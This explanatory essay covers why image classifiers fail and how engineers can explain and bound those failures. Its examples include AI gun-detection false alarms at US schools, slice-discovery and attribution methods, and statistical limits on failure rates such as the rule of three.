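Past errors can predict future ones very well if the same inputs recur. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, studied a model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that reads screenshots of simulated phone apps and lists the buttons, icons and text for another program to use. They recorded which screen elements the model missed or misread in about 2,000 screenshots, then gave it new tasks in the same apps.

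In the new tasks, 93.2% of the model's errors fell on elements it had misread before, although these made up only 36% of the elements it read. An element it had misread before was about 24 times as likely to cause an error as one it had not. When the model got the same text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases. Xu and Wang could predict errors with an AUROC of 0.827 from the error rates of similar elements, and adding each element's own history raised this to 0.981.

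The errors were so predictable largely because the simulator draws repeated screens identically. Xu and Wang got 70% of the benefit of retraining the model on stored screenshots just by looking up the correct text for screens that matched one exactly. An inspection camera that photographs the same parts from the same position might produce images that are nearly as repetitive. Most ordinary photographs never recur exactly, and even nearly identical ones can get different answers, as the video frames of a swimming alligator showed. A list of past errors is therefore much less useful for predicting a classifier's errors on new photographs.

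## What an explanation of a failure can establish

Engineers can try to explain an error they could not foresee. After a public failure, people may offer several explanations within days, and often nobody checks which is right.

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a bag of crisps. At 7:04 pm, Omnilert software that searched the school's camera images for guns sent an alert about him. The Baltimore Banner reports that safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, contacted a school police officer. According to CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, police with drawn guns then detained four teenagers before finding out that the object was a bag of crisps.

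Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag. Allen's grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race. That reasoning does not rule out bias, because software can raise more false alarms about one racial group than another even if race is not one of its inputs.

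People also disagree about whether the picture is a clear case. In Tangermann's *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun*, the spokesperson says it still looks like a gun to most people. If so, it may not count as an in-specification input. But a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026 alleges that three officials recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes, and that the alert carried a confidence of 90% (described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). The press coverage mentions no test of any of the explanations.

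Seven weeks later, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes a police report that he held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. He was also wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day. A co-founder of ZeroEyes pointed to the pose and denied that the company had made an error. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* reports that the software had learned from images of more than 100 types of firearm, so the shape of the clarinet may have mattered too. Again, the coverage mentions no attempt to separate the effects of the pose, the costume and the instrument.

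### Five kinds of evidence

The table puts the evidence for an explanation in rough order, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible story | Explanations that contradict the known facts | Every other story that fits |
| A pattern across failures | An isolated accident | Whether the shared feature causes the errors or only accompanies them |
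| A change to the image that reverses the error | That the changed feature made no difference to this answer | Other features that also contributed, and side effects of the edit |
| A change to the training data that reverses the error after retraining | That those training images made no difference | Other training images, and luck if there were only a few training runs |
| Correct prediction of new failures | That someone fitted the explanation to errors they had already seen | Whether the feature is a cause or a reliable sign of one |

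A careful count of thousands of errors can still be better evidence than one clumsy edit, and an explanation is most convincing when several kinds of evidence support it.

### Stories that fit

In a well-known story, researchers trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work perfectly until they discovered that it had learned something else. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, while in another the tanks appeared in good weather. In one version, the shadows fell at different angles because the army drove its tanks in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch to photograph the empty landscape. In another, two rolls of film were developed differently, so one set of pictures was darker.

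Several people searched for more than five years without finding a primary source for the legend. It probably grew from a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural network research. The researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. The versions of the legend can't all be true of the same network, but they are all plausible, so plausibility doesn't help in choosing between them.

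The essay also traces a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. That network existed, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. By 2017, a writer was retelling the story as if the bad training had been an accident.

Many explanations of real errors are no better supported. One example is calling an image rare only after a classifier has got it wrong. Another is blaming a spurious correlation after looking at a single error. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel and Peychev and colleagues' program seldom assigned the same errors to that category.

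### Error slices

An explanation of one failure gains support if it also fits others. An error slice is a describable group of images on which a model errs much more often than average. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many training images of collapsed lungs show a drain, and the classifiers learned to rely on it. As a result, they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment.

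The Baltimore County schools could also look for slices. Their software has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Someone could count how often the software flags hands in a certain position, shiny bags or people with dark skin, and compare this with how often each appears in front of the cameras. The second count is essential because if most of the false alarms involve phones, this may only mean that students hold phones more often than anything else.

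Engineers usually search for slices by looking through misclassified images, which is slow and makes it easy to find what one expects. Domino, the method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, automates the search:

1. A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. It can do the same for text.
2. A program sorts the images into groups. Images in a group should have similar numbers, the same label and the same answer from the classifier. If the label and the answer differ, the group is an error slice.
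3. The program describes each slice with the phrase whose own list of numbers is closest to it.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write out the quantity that the second step makes as large as possible:

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(u_i | S_j) [P(y_i | S_j) P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

Here S_j is a group, u_i is the list of numbers for image i, y_i is its label and ŷ_i is the classifier's answer. If γ is 0, the program groups images only by appearance. A larger γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same mistake, even if the images look less alike.

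The Domino paper tests its method on 1,235 constructed cases, each with a known slice of data that has a high error rate. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35%. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has no such slices.

PromptAttack, a method by Metzen and colleagues, doesn't require photographs of the slice because it generates images of groups an expert has listed. It ranks the groups by the median probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The researchers chose the median because the image generator sometimes leaves out part of a description or draws the wrong object, and a few such pictures could distort an average. If the generator gets most pictures of a group wrong, however, even the median will be low for a sound classifier, so someone has to inspect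 the pictures.

### Finding a group without finding the cause

A description of a slice identifies images the classifier gets wrong, but the feature it describes may not cause the errors. Liu and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers with three deliberate faults and checked whether a version of Domino could find the affected group, using the images, the doctors' reports, the technical data stored with each X-ray (the metadata), or a combination. For the ten most typical images in a slice, the table gives the average share that belonged to the affected group. The comparison column gives the group's share of all misclassified images.

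| Fault in the training data | All errors, without slices | Slices from images alone | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices appear mostly in patients without a collapsed lung | 47% | 57% | 64% (images and metadata) |
| Side views of enlarged hearts are very rare | 30% | 62% | 91% (metadata alone) |
| 30% of labels are wrong on frontal views with a disease | 67% | 67% | 74% (reports and metadata) |

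The side views were easy to find because the metadata record the angle of each X-ray. These figures also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers reported the best match among up to five slices for each classifier. An engineer who didn't already know the answer could not have identified that slice.

A program then looked for words that were more common in the reports and metadata of the failed images. For the failures caused by devices, it found "tube" and "line", which point to the real cause. For the failures caused by wrong labels, it found "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal views, so the word identifies the right group. But an engineer who read it would probably conclude that the classifier has trouble with portable X-rays and collect more of them, even though the problem was the labels.

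Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that methods such as Domino take their descriptions from a separate model, which knows nothing about how the classifier reached its answer. Their own method works on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first estimates the probability of each item on a list of concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then calculates the class from these estimates alone. An engineer can overwrite one estimate and watch the answer change. CB-SLICE scores concept i by

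T_i = (1 − c_i) D(y₀, y) + c_i D(y₁, y)

where c_i is the estimated probability that the concept is present, y is the model's original set of class probabilities, and y₀ and y₁ are the sets it gives when the engineer declares the concept absent or present. D measures how much two sets differ. The method selects the concepts with the highest scores and groups the errors that share the same mistakes about them.

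This ties the explanation to the model's actual calculation, and Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods. However, a high-confidence mistake about a concept can receive a low score. For example, if the model assigns a 99% probability to a lesion being asymmetrical and it isn't, the correction gets a weight of only 1%. Most image classifiers also have no layer of named concepts to overwrite.

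A person has to turn a slice into a hypothesis. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) showed 15 people 40 slices, produced by Domino and another method, and asked where an object-detection model did badly. The slices helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but the participants still had difficulty forming correct hypotheses, since the obvious guess can be wrong. If every failure in a slice shows a bicycle at night, a person might guess that the model does badly on bicycles at night, but it may get most other pictures of bicycles at night right.

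### Heat maps

Engineers often use a heat map to try to find the cause of a single error. The map colours the parts of the image that seem to have mattered most. To make a simple one, engineers calculate how much the score of the chosen class would change if each pixel alone were slightly brighter, then colour the pixels with the largest effect.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the outlines of objects. Other methods passed this check, including the simple one described above.

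A method can pass this check and still be little use for finding an unknown fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), trained networks that demonstrably relied on a planted signal, then tested whether explanations would reveal the signal to someone who didn't know what to look for. The heat maps mostly did not, especially when the signal had no clear location, as with a blurred background. The heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

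The failure of the classifier that looked for snow is easier to explain. After its makers showed people which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, almost all of them identified the snow. Snow is easy to see and lies apart from the animal, so a highlighted patch of it is easy to interpret. At Kenwood High School, the student was holding the bag, so a highlighted patch there would fit the inspector general's explanation and Omnilert's equally well.

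### Changing the image

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature and run the classifier again. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone. By searching for the most misleading background for each object, the researchers could make a classifier fail on up to 87.5% of the images whose objects it recognised correctly. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background.

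This is strong evidence that backgrounds can cause errors. It doesn't show how many ordinary errors they cause, because the researchers picked the worst backgrounds they could find. Pasting also leaves unnatural edges, so a careful study needs a control in which the new background comes from another image of the same class.

If an edit reverses an error, the edited feature contributed to it, but other features may have been just as important. Suppose a hypothetical gun detector adds up points and raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. A rifle-like pose is worth 2 points, the outline of a clarinet 1.5 and a camouflage costume 1, which makes 4.5. Removing any one of these features brings the total below 4 and stops the false alarm, so three investigators who each tested a different feature could each conclude that they had found the cause.

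An investigator can also make the opposite mistake. If the same detector raised an alarm at 2 points, removing any one feature would leave the alarm on, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that none of the features mattered. To separate the effects of three features, engineers need to test all eight combinations. Real networks are harder to analyze because the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

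Engineers can also look for the part of an image that is enough to produce an answer, instead of the change that reverses it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues masked the least important pixels of an image step by step, keeping the network's confidence in its answer as high as possible. On CIFAR-10, the networks classified images with only 5% of their pixels left as accurately as complete images, and with slightly more confidence on average. To a person, the remaining pixels look like scattered dots. The researchers also found that misclassifications often rest on fewer pixels than correct answers do.

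The network can reach its answer from these dots alone, but this does not prove that it relied on them in the full image, where other pixels may also have been enough. Carter and colleagues found that new networks trained only on such images lost little accuracy, which shows that the dots carry information about the classes. However, some of that information may come from how the pixels were selected. The selection used the first network, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reflect that network's answer.

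The dots were also specific to one network. The ResNet-18 used to select them classified the masked test images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8%. An explanation of one network's classification may therefore not apply to another network, even if both classified the original photograph the same way.

### Failures of seeing and failures of knowledge

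Changes to the input can also show at which stage a general-purpose model went wrong. A question such as "What area is this insect native to?" requires the model to recognise the insect and to know where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated the two for four models on 6,979 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They had already dropped every question that any of the models could answer with a blank white picture in place of the real one. For each remaining question, they ran a sequence of tests:

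1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct thing, by name, and repeated the question with three wrong names of the same type. A model passed if it said yes to the right name and no to the other three. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries.
2. If a model recognised the subject but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. A right answer now meant that the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture.
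3. If the answer was still wrong, they recorded the fact as unknown to the model.

Given a picture of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, one model placed the building in Beijing. When asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the model answered no and identified it as the Forbidden City, so it had failed to recognise the building. Another wrong answer placed a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, on the east coast of North America. The model had recognised the moth, so the error came after recognition. All four models made errors both in recognition and after it.

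The researchers also created failures caused by poor picture quality. They took pictures that a model recognised and made them gradually worse, with blur, noise and compression, until recognition failed. The cause of these failures is certain because the researchers introduced it. But they set the number of these cases to match the number of unrecognised subjects, so the totals don't measure how often poor picture quality causes errors in ordinary use.

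The sequence is a sensible way to decide what to repair, though Vo and colleagues warn that its categories are not established causes. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a pale tussock moth, yet be unable to produce the name itself. Supplying the name in the second test therefore removes a problem of seeing as well as one of memory. Vo and colleagues also trained small programs to predict the type of failure from the models' internal calculations before the models answered. Using these predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. This gain does not confirm every diagnosis, since a model given the relevant fact may answer correctly whatever its original problem was.

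### Similar training images and conflicting copies

Editing an image shows what a trained network responds to, but engineers have to look at the training data to learn how it came to respond that way. Vasudevan and colleagues searched ImageNet for the ten training images most similar to each of their first model's errors. For one photograph that the model wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. The model had apparently learned to call a pile of dishes a dishwasher. It also labelled a hammer "shovel". The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten of the most similar training images. No other hammer in the validation set was outdoors.

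Both explanations are convincing, but the evidence for them is only correlational. The team measured similarity with a version of the model that had not yet been trained on ImageNet, and two images can be similar without one affecting how the model classifies the other. To test the first explanation, someone would have to remove or relabel the photographs of dishes, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears.

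The team did run such a test on another suspected cause, the conflicting labels on the training-set copies of 797 validation images. They deleted the 831 copies (some images had more than one) and then retrained both ViT-3B (their first model) and a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model and measure | All test images | Copied images only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original labels | 76.0% → 76.0% | 26.9% → 40.2% |
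| ResNet-50, multi-label | 84.8% → 84.6% | 80.1% → 82.1% |
| ViT-3B, original labels | 89.5% → 89.4% | 42.5% → 45.1% |
| ViT-3B, multi-label | 97.8% → 97.4% | 93.4% → 94.0% |

Overall accuracy did not rise for either model, but it is too coarse a measure to refute the explanation. ResNet-50 gained 13.3 percentage points on the 797 copied images, or about 106 more correct answers. In a test of 50,000 images, that is only 0.2 points, which ordinary differences between two training runs can hide.

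On the copied images, the conflicting labels clearly affected ResNet-50's answers, but most of those answers had not been real errors. Multi-label accuracy rose by only 2 points. Vasudevan and colleagues checked 331 of the copies and found that the training label was also valid for 66% of them. In many cases, deleting a copy probably just made the network switch from one correct label to another. The fall in ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy may also be partly an artefact, because the panel had reviewed the original model's unusual answers and accepted many of them. If nobody reviewed the retrained model's new answers, some correct ones would have counted as errors.

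Retraining has two further pitfalls. If engineers add the misclassified photograph itself to the training set, the network will probably memorise it, and the error will disappear whatever caused it. The error can also disappear by chance. Suppose 40% of training runs produce a network that misclassifies an image. If an engineer finds the error in one run, deletes some irrelevant photographs and trains again, the error will disappear 60% of the time. With 100 runs before the change and 100 after, chance alone would typically move the error rate by about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 40% to 10% would be convincing.

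### Estimating the effect of each training image

Retraining without each of ImageNet's training images in turn would take far too long, so data attribution methods try to estimate what would happen. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that needs only one trained network. If engineers removed training image z and retrained, the loss on a test image t would change by about

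(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training images, and ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) are the slopes of the loss on the test image t and the training image z with respect to every weight. H describes how the slope of the average training loss changes with the weights. If the result is positive, removing z would raise the loss on the test image, so z was helping. If it is negative, z may have contributed to the error.

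The formula assumes that training has found the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, so that removing one image shifts this point only slightly. Deep networks meet neither condition exactly. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the formula's estimates and the results of actual retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported much weaker agreement for larger networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explained part of the mismatch. The formula is poor at predicting what happens when engineers retrain a network from scratch, but much better at predicting how an already trained network would shift if they adjusted it slightly.

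Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022), avoid the formula's assumptions by brute force. The researchers trained hundreds of thousands of small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a simple sum that predicts how strongly a network will favour the correct class:

prediction = b + Σ_i w_i × (1 if training image i was included, otherwise 0)

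The weight w_i estimates how much training image i helps or hurts on this test image. The researchers checked their sums on parts of the training set that they had not used for fitting, and the predictions were close to the results of actual training. This supports an explanation far better than similarity between pictures does. Feldman and Zhang's experiment with 2,000 networks measured much the same thing as w_i, one training image at a time. Estimating the weights takes too much computation for large models, though, and the weights describe the average over many runs. One particular network's error may still depend on its random start.

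### Predicting new failures

An explanation devised after an error should also hold for errors that nobody has seen yet. If the model called a hammer a shovel because the hammer was standing upright outdoors, it should often make the same mistake with other upright hammers outdoors. Engineers could test this with 50 new photographs each of upright hammers outdoors, hammers lying on the grass, and upright hammers indoors. Before running the model, they would write down which group should have the most errors.

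Suppose the model misclassifies 30 of the upright hammers outdoors and two or three in each of the other groups. It would then be very hard to dismiss the explanation as one made up to fit a single photograph. If the model misclassified just as many hammers lying on the grass, the errors would depend on the setting, not on whether the hammer was upright.

An explanation can predict failures successfully and still name the wrong cause. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels, "portable" would have predicted new failures fairly well, because the portable X-rays were mostly the ones whose training labels the researchers had corrupted. Exposing the mistake would have required predicting the effect of a change, such as correcting the labels and retraining the model. The errors should largely disappear if the wrong labels caused them, but the error rate should change little if portable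 X-rays are inherently hard to read.

The explanations from Baltimore County also lead to different predictions. If the position of the student's hand caused the alert, a phone or a wallet held in the same way should also trigger an alert, in any light. If the lighting and the colouring of the bag were responsible, the same bag should trigger an alert in the same light when someone holds it differently, and a plain paper bag should not. The school district could film all of these cases with the original camera in one evening.

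## Bounding the failure rate without knowing the cases

An engineer can put an upper limit on a classifier's failure rate by testing it on a random sample of correctly labelled images, even if the classifier makes no errors in the test and nobody knows what its failures look like. This requires no training runs, whereas finding the cause of a single error can take hundreds.

### The rule of three

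Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of all images, and an engineer tests it on n images drawn independently. It gets each one right with probability 1 − p, and all of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this is about 5%. A classifier that fails on at least 0.1% of images would therefore make no errors on such a test at most about one time in 20.

To find the limit for any n, set the probability of a perfect score to 5% and take logarithms:

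n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be as high as 3%.

To show that a classifier fails on fewer than one image in a million, an engineer needs to test it on about 3 million images without a failure. At ten seconds per image, labelling them would take more than 8,000 hours.

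The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular classifier meets the limit. To calculate that probability, we have to assume something about the failure rate before the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) model an observer who initially knows nothing about the rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. Likewise, after 3 million images without an error, there is an even chance of at least one error in the next 3 million. Under this assumption, the probability that the true rate exceeds 3/n is also about 5%.

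### When the test finds some failures

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published a more general method in 1934. If the classifier fails on k of the n images, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. When k is 0, the sum is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the rule of three again.

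| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Images needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

Engineers have to choose the number of test images, n, before they start testing. If they keep adding images until the result looks good enough, a bad classifier has more than a 5% chance of passing.

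The method can also give a lower limit. EVA-02 got 886 of 28,685 clearly labelled ImageNet photographs wrong, so, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, its error rate on photographs of this kind is between about 2.9% and 3.3%.

### What the calculation assumes

The test images must come from the same distribution as the images the system receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several ways the two can differ. A worn mounting may make the camera vibrate, there may be more fog than anyone planned for, or some situations may have been too dangerous to photograph.

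The limit can be far too low if the classifier is used on a different mix of images from the one it was tested on. Suppose it makes no errors on 3 million test images, of which 1% are night scenes. The 30,000 night scenes only show that its error rate at night is below 1 in 10,000. If half the images in use are night scenes, the overall error rate could be about 1 in 20,000, 50 times the limit calculated from the whole test.

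The images must also be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3 million frames in about 28 hours, but if each scene lasts ten seconds, those frames show only 10,000 scenes. If the classifier got each scene either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would amount to 10,000 trials, and the limit would be 3 in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Real classifiers fall between these limits because their answers can change from frame to frame. An engineer can avoid the problem by using one random frame per scene, but then needs 3 million scenes to reach the one-in-a-million limit.

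The result applies only to the model that was tested. Retraining replaces some errors with new ones, so engineers have to start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. Engineers also need new test images after a repair. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that debugging a system until it passes a set of tests only rids it of the errors those tests can find.

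Finally, the labels must be correct. If 0.1% of 3 million labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail 3,000 times, so people have to review every apparent failure. This review misses cases in which the classifier gives the same wrong label. If the classifier repeats 1% of the 3,000 wrong labels, 30 real errors go uncounted, or ten per million images.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument and note that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. As tests get longer, doubts about whether the test itself can be trusted matter more, including doubts about the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is right. For an image classifier, the oracle is usually a label that a person chose.

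### Very high reliability

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one failure in a million. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

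If the system processes ten inputs a second, its failure rate must not exceed about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the rule of three, confirming this for an image classifier would require correctly classifying about 10¹⁵ labelled images without an error. The requirement for a classifier inside a larger system can be less strict, because a car or an aircraft can often tolerate one wrong answer if the next few are right.

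Butler and Finelli also show that the test becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take 1.3 years. That still requires more than 400 million tests, so for an image classifier, labelling the images would be a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

Even if engineers extrapolate from past improvements, they may still need impractically long tests. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If this trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of running time.

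Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

The limit these results set depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they objected to readers who had attributed a single limit for all systems to them.

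### Why fixing known failures may not help

A failure rate can be easy to measure but hard to reduce. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Engineers drive it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the engineers will see each kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1% of them. After they fix these, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

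The engineers would see about 1,000 surprises in either case, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 6%. But they can't tell from the rate whether fixing the known problems will help. They can tell the two cases apart with the Good–Turing method, because about 990 kinds of surprise would appear exactly once in the second case and almost none would in the first.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and a fix for one surprise may also prevent similar ones. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, accepts that engineers can use road data to anticipate whole classes of unusual situations, but argues that cars will also need to detect surprises and stay safe when they meet one.

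Koopman adds in a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a road worker holding one up, but a car should stop and then drive on at the fixed sign, and stay stopped for the worker. Retraining may also fail to fix a known problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses.

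### Separate rates for separate situations

An overall rate can hide situations in which a system does much worse. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate counts for each combination of conditions, such as the weather and the time of day. They tested the method on YOLOv12, an object detector, by measuring how often it found the people in photographs taken from cars. If it found r people in a situation and missed s, they estimate the share it finds as

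(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added numbers pull the estimate towards one half when there is little data. A second figure, 2/(r + s + 2), measures uncertainty. It is 1 when there is no data and falls towards 0 as data accumulates.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
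| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

For the last row, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a range of about 8% to 45%, so the detector probably does perform worse in fog at dawn or dusk. The true range may be wider, because some of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph and so would not be independent trials.

Herd and colleagues then combine the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. The overall estimate is still 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as high as when they add up all the counts. Adding up the counts leaves out the uncertainty about rare situations and how common they are.

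Dividing the data also makes it harder to prove that a failure rate is low. If engineers split 3 million error-free images equally among 100 situations, each situation has 30,000 images and an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. The average of these limits is also 1 in 10,000, although the undivided test supports a limit of 1 in a million. Averaging the limits assumes that every situation fails at its upper limit, which is very unlikely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when its limits are combined in this way.

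The number of situations also multiplies with every condition that engineers add, so many of them will have little or no data. Herd and colleagues assume a constant failure rate within each situation, but acknowledge that failures may cluster in smaller groups, such as people in dark clothing at night. Their method cannot account for situations that nobody has listed.

### Two classifiers instead of one

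Engineers may hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining classifiers that are each only fairly reliable. The probability that classifiers A and B both fail on an image is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

If models A and B each fail on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.01%, or 100 images in a million. But if B fails on 30% of the images A gets wrong, both fail on 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. An overlap of 30% is realistic. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared two models, the stronger one initially appeared to repeat about 45% of the weaker one's errors.

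Software engineers have studied the same problem since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some critics replied that better development practices can make failures independent, and Knight and Leveson answered that this needed scientific proof. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

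Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written separately will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and each of two classifiers misclassifies half of the hard images and about 0.5% of the others. Each then has an error rate of 1%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both fail on about 0.25% of all images, 25 times as many as full independence would imply.

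Assuming that programs fail independently can make a system look far safer than it is. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs, in a system that runs them every second and fails if two or more are wrong at once. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't.

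Engineers can avoid the assumption by testing the pair as a single system. If two classifiers never fail together on 30,000 random images, their joint failure rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. A single classifier would need the same number of images to establish the same limit, so redundancy may make a system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove a given failure rate.

### Using a rate without knowing the cases

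Suppose a company processes 10 million images a year and has shown that its classifier fails on fewer than one image in a million. It can then expect fewer than ten errors a year on average. Without knowing which images the classifier will get wrong, the company can use this figure to decide whether to use the classifier, how much money to set aside for mistakes, or whether people would do better.

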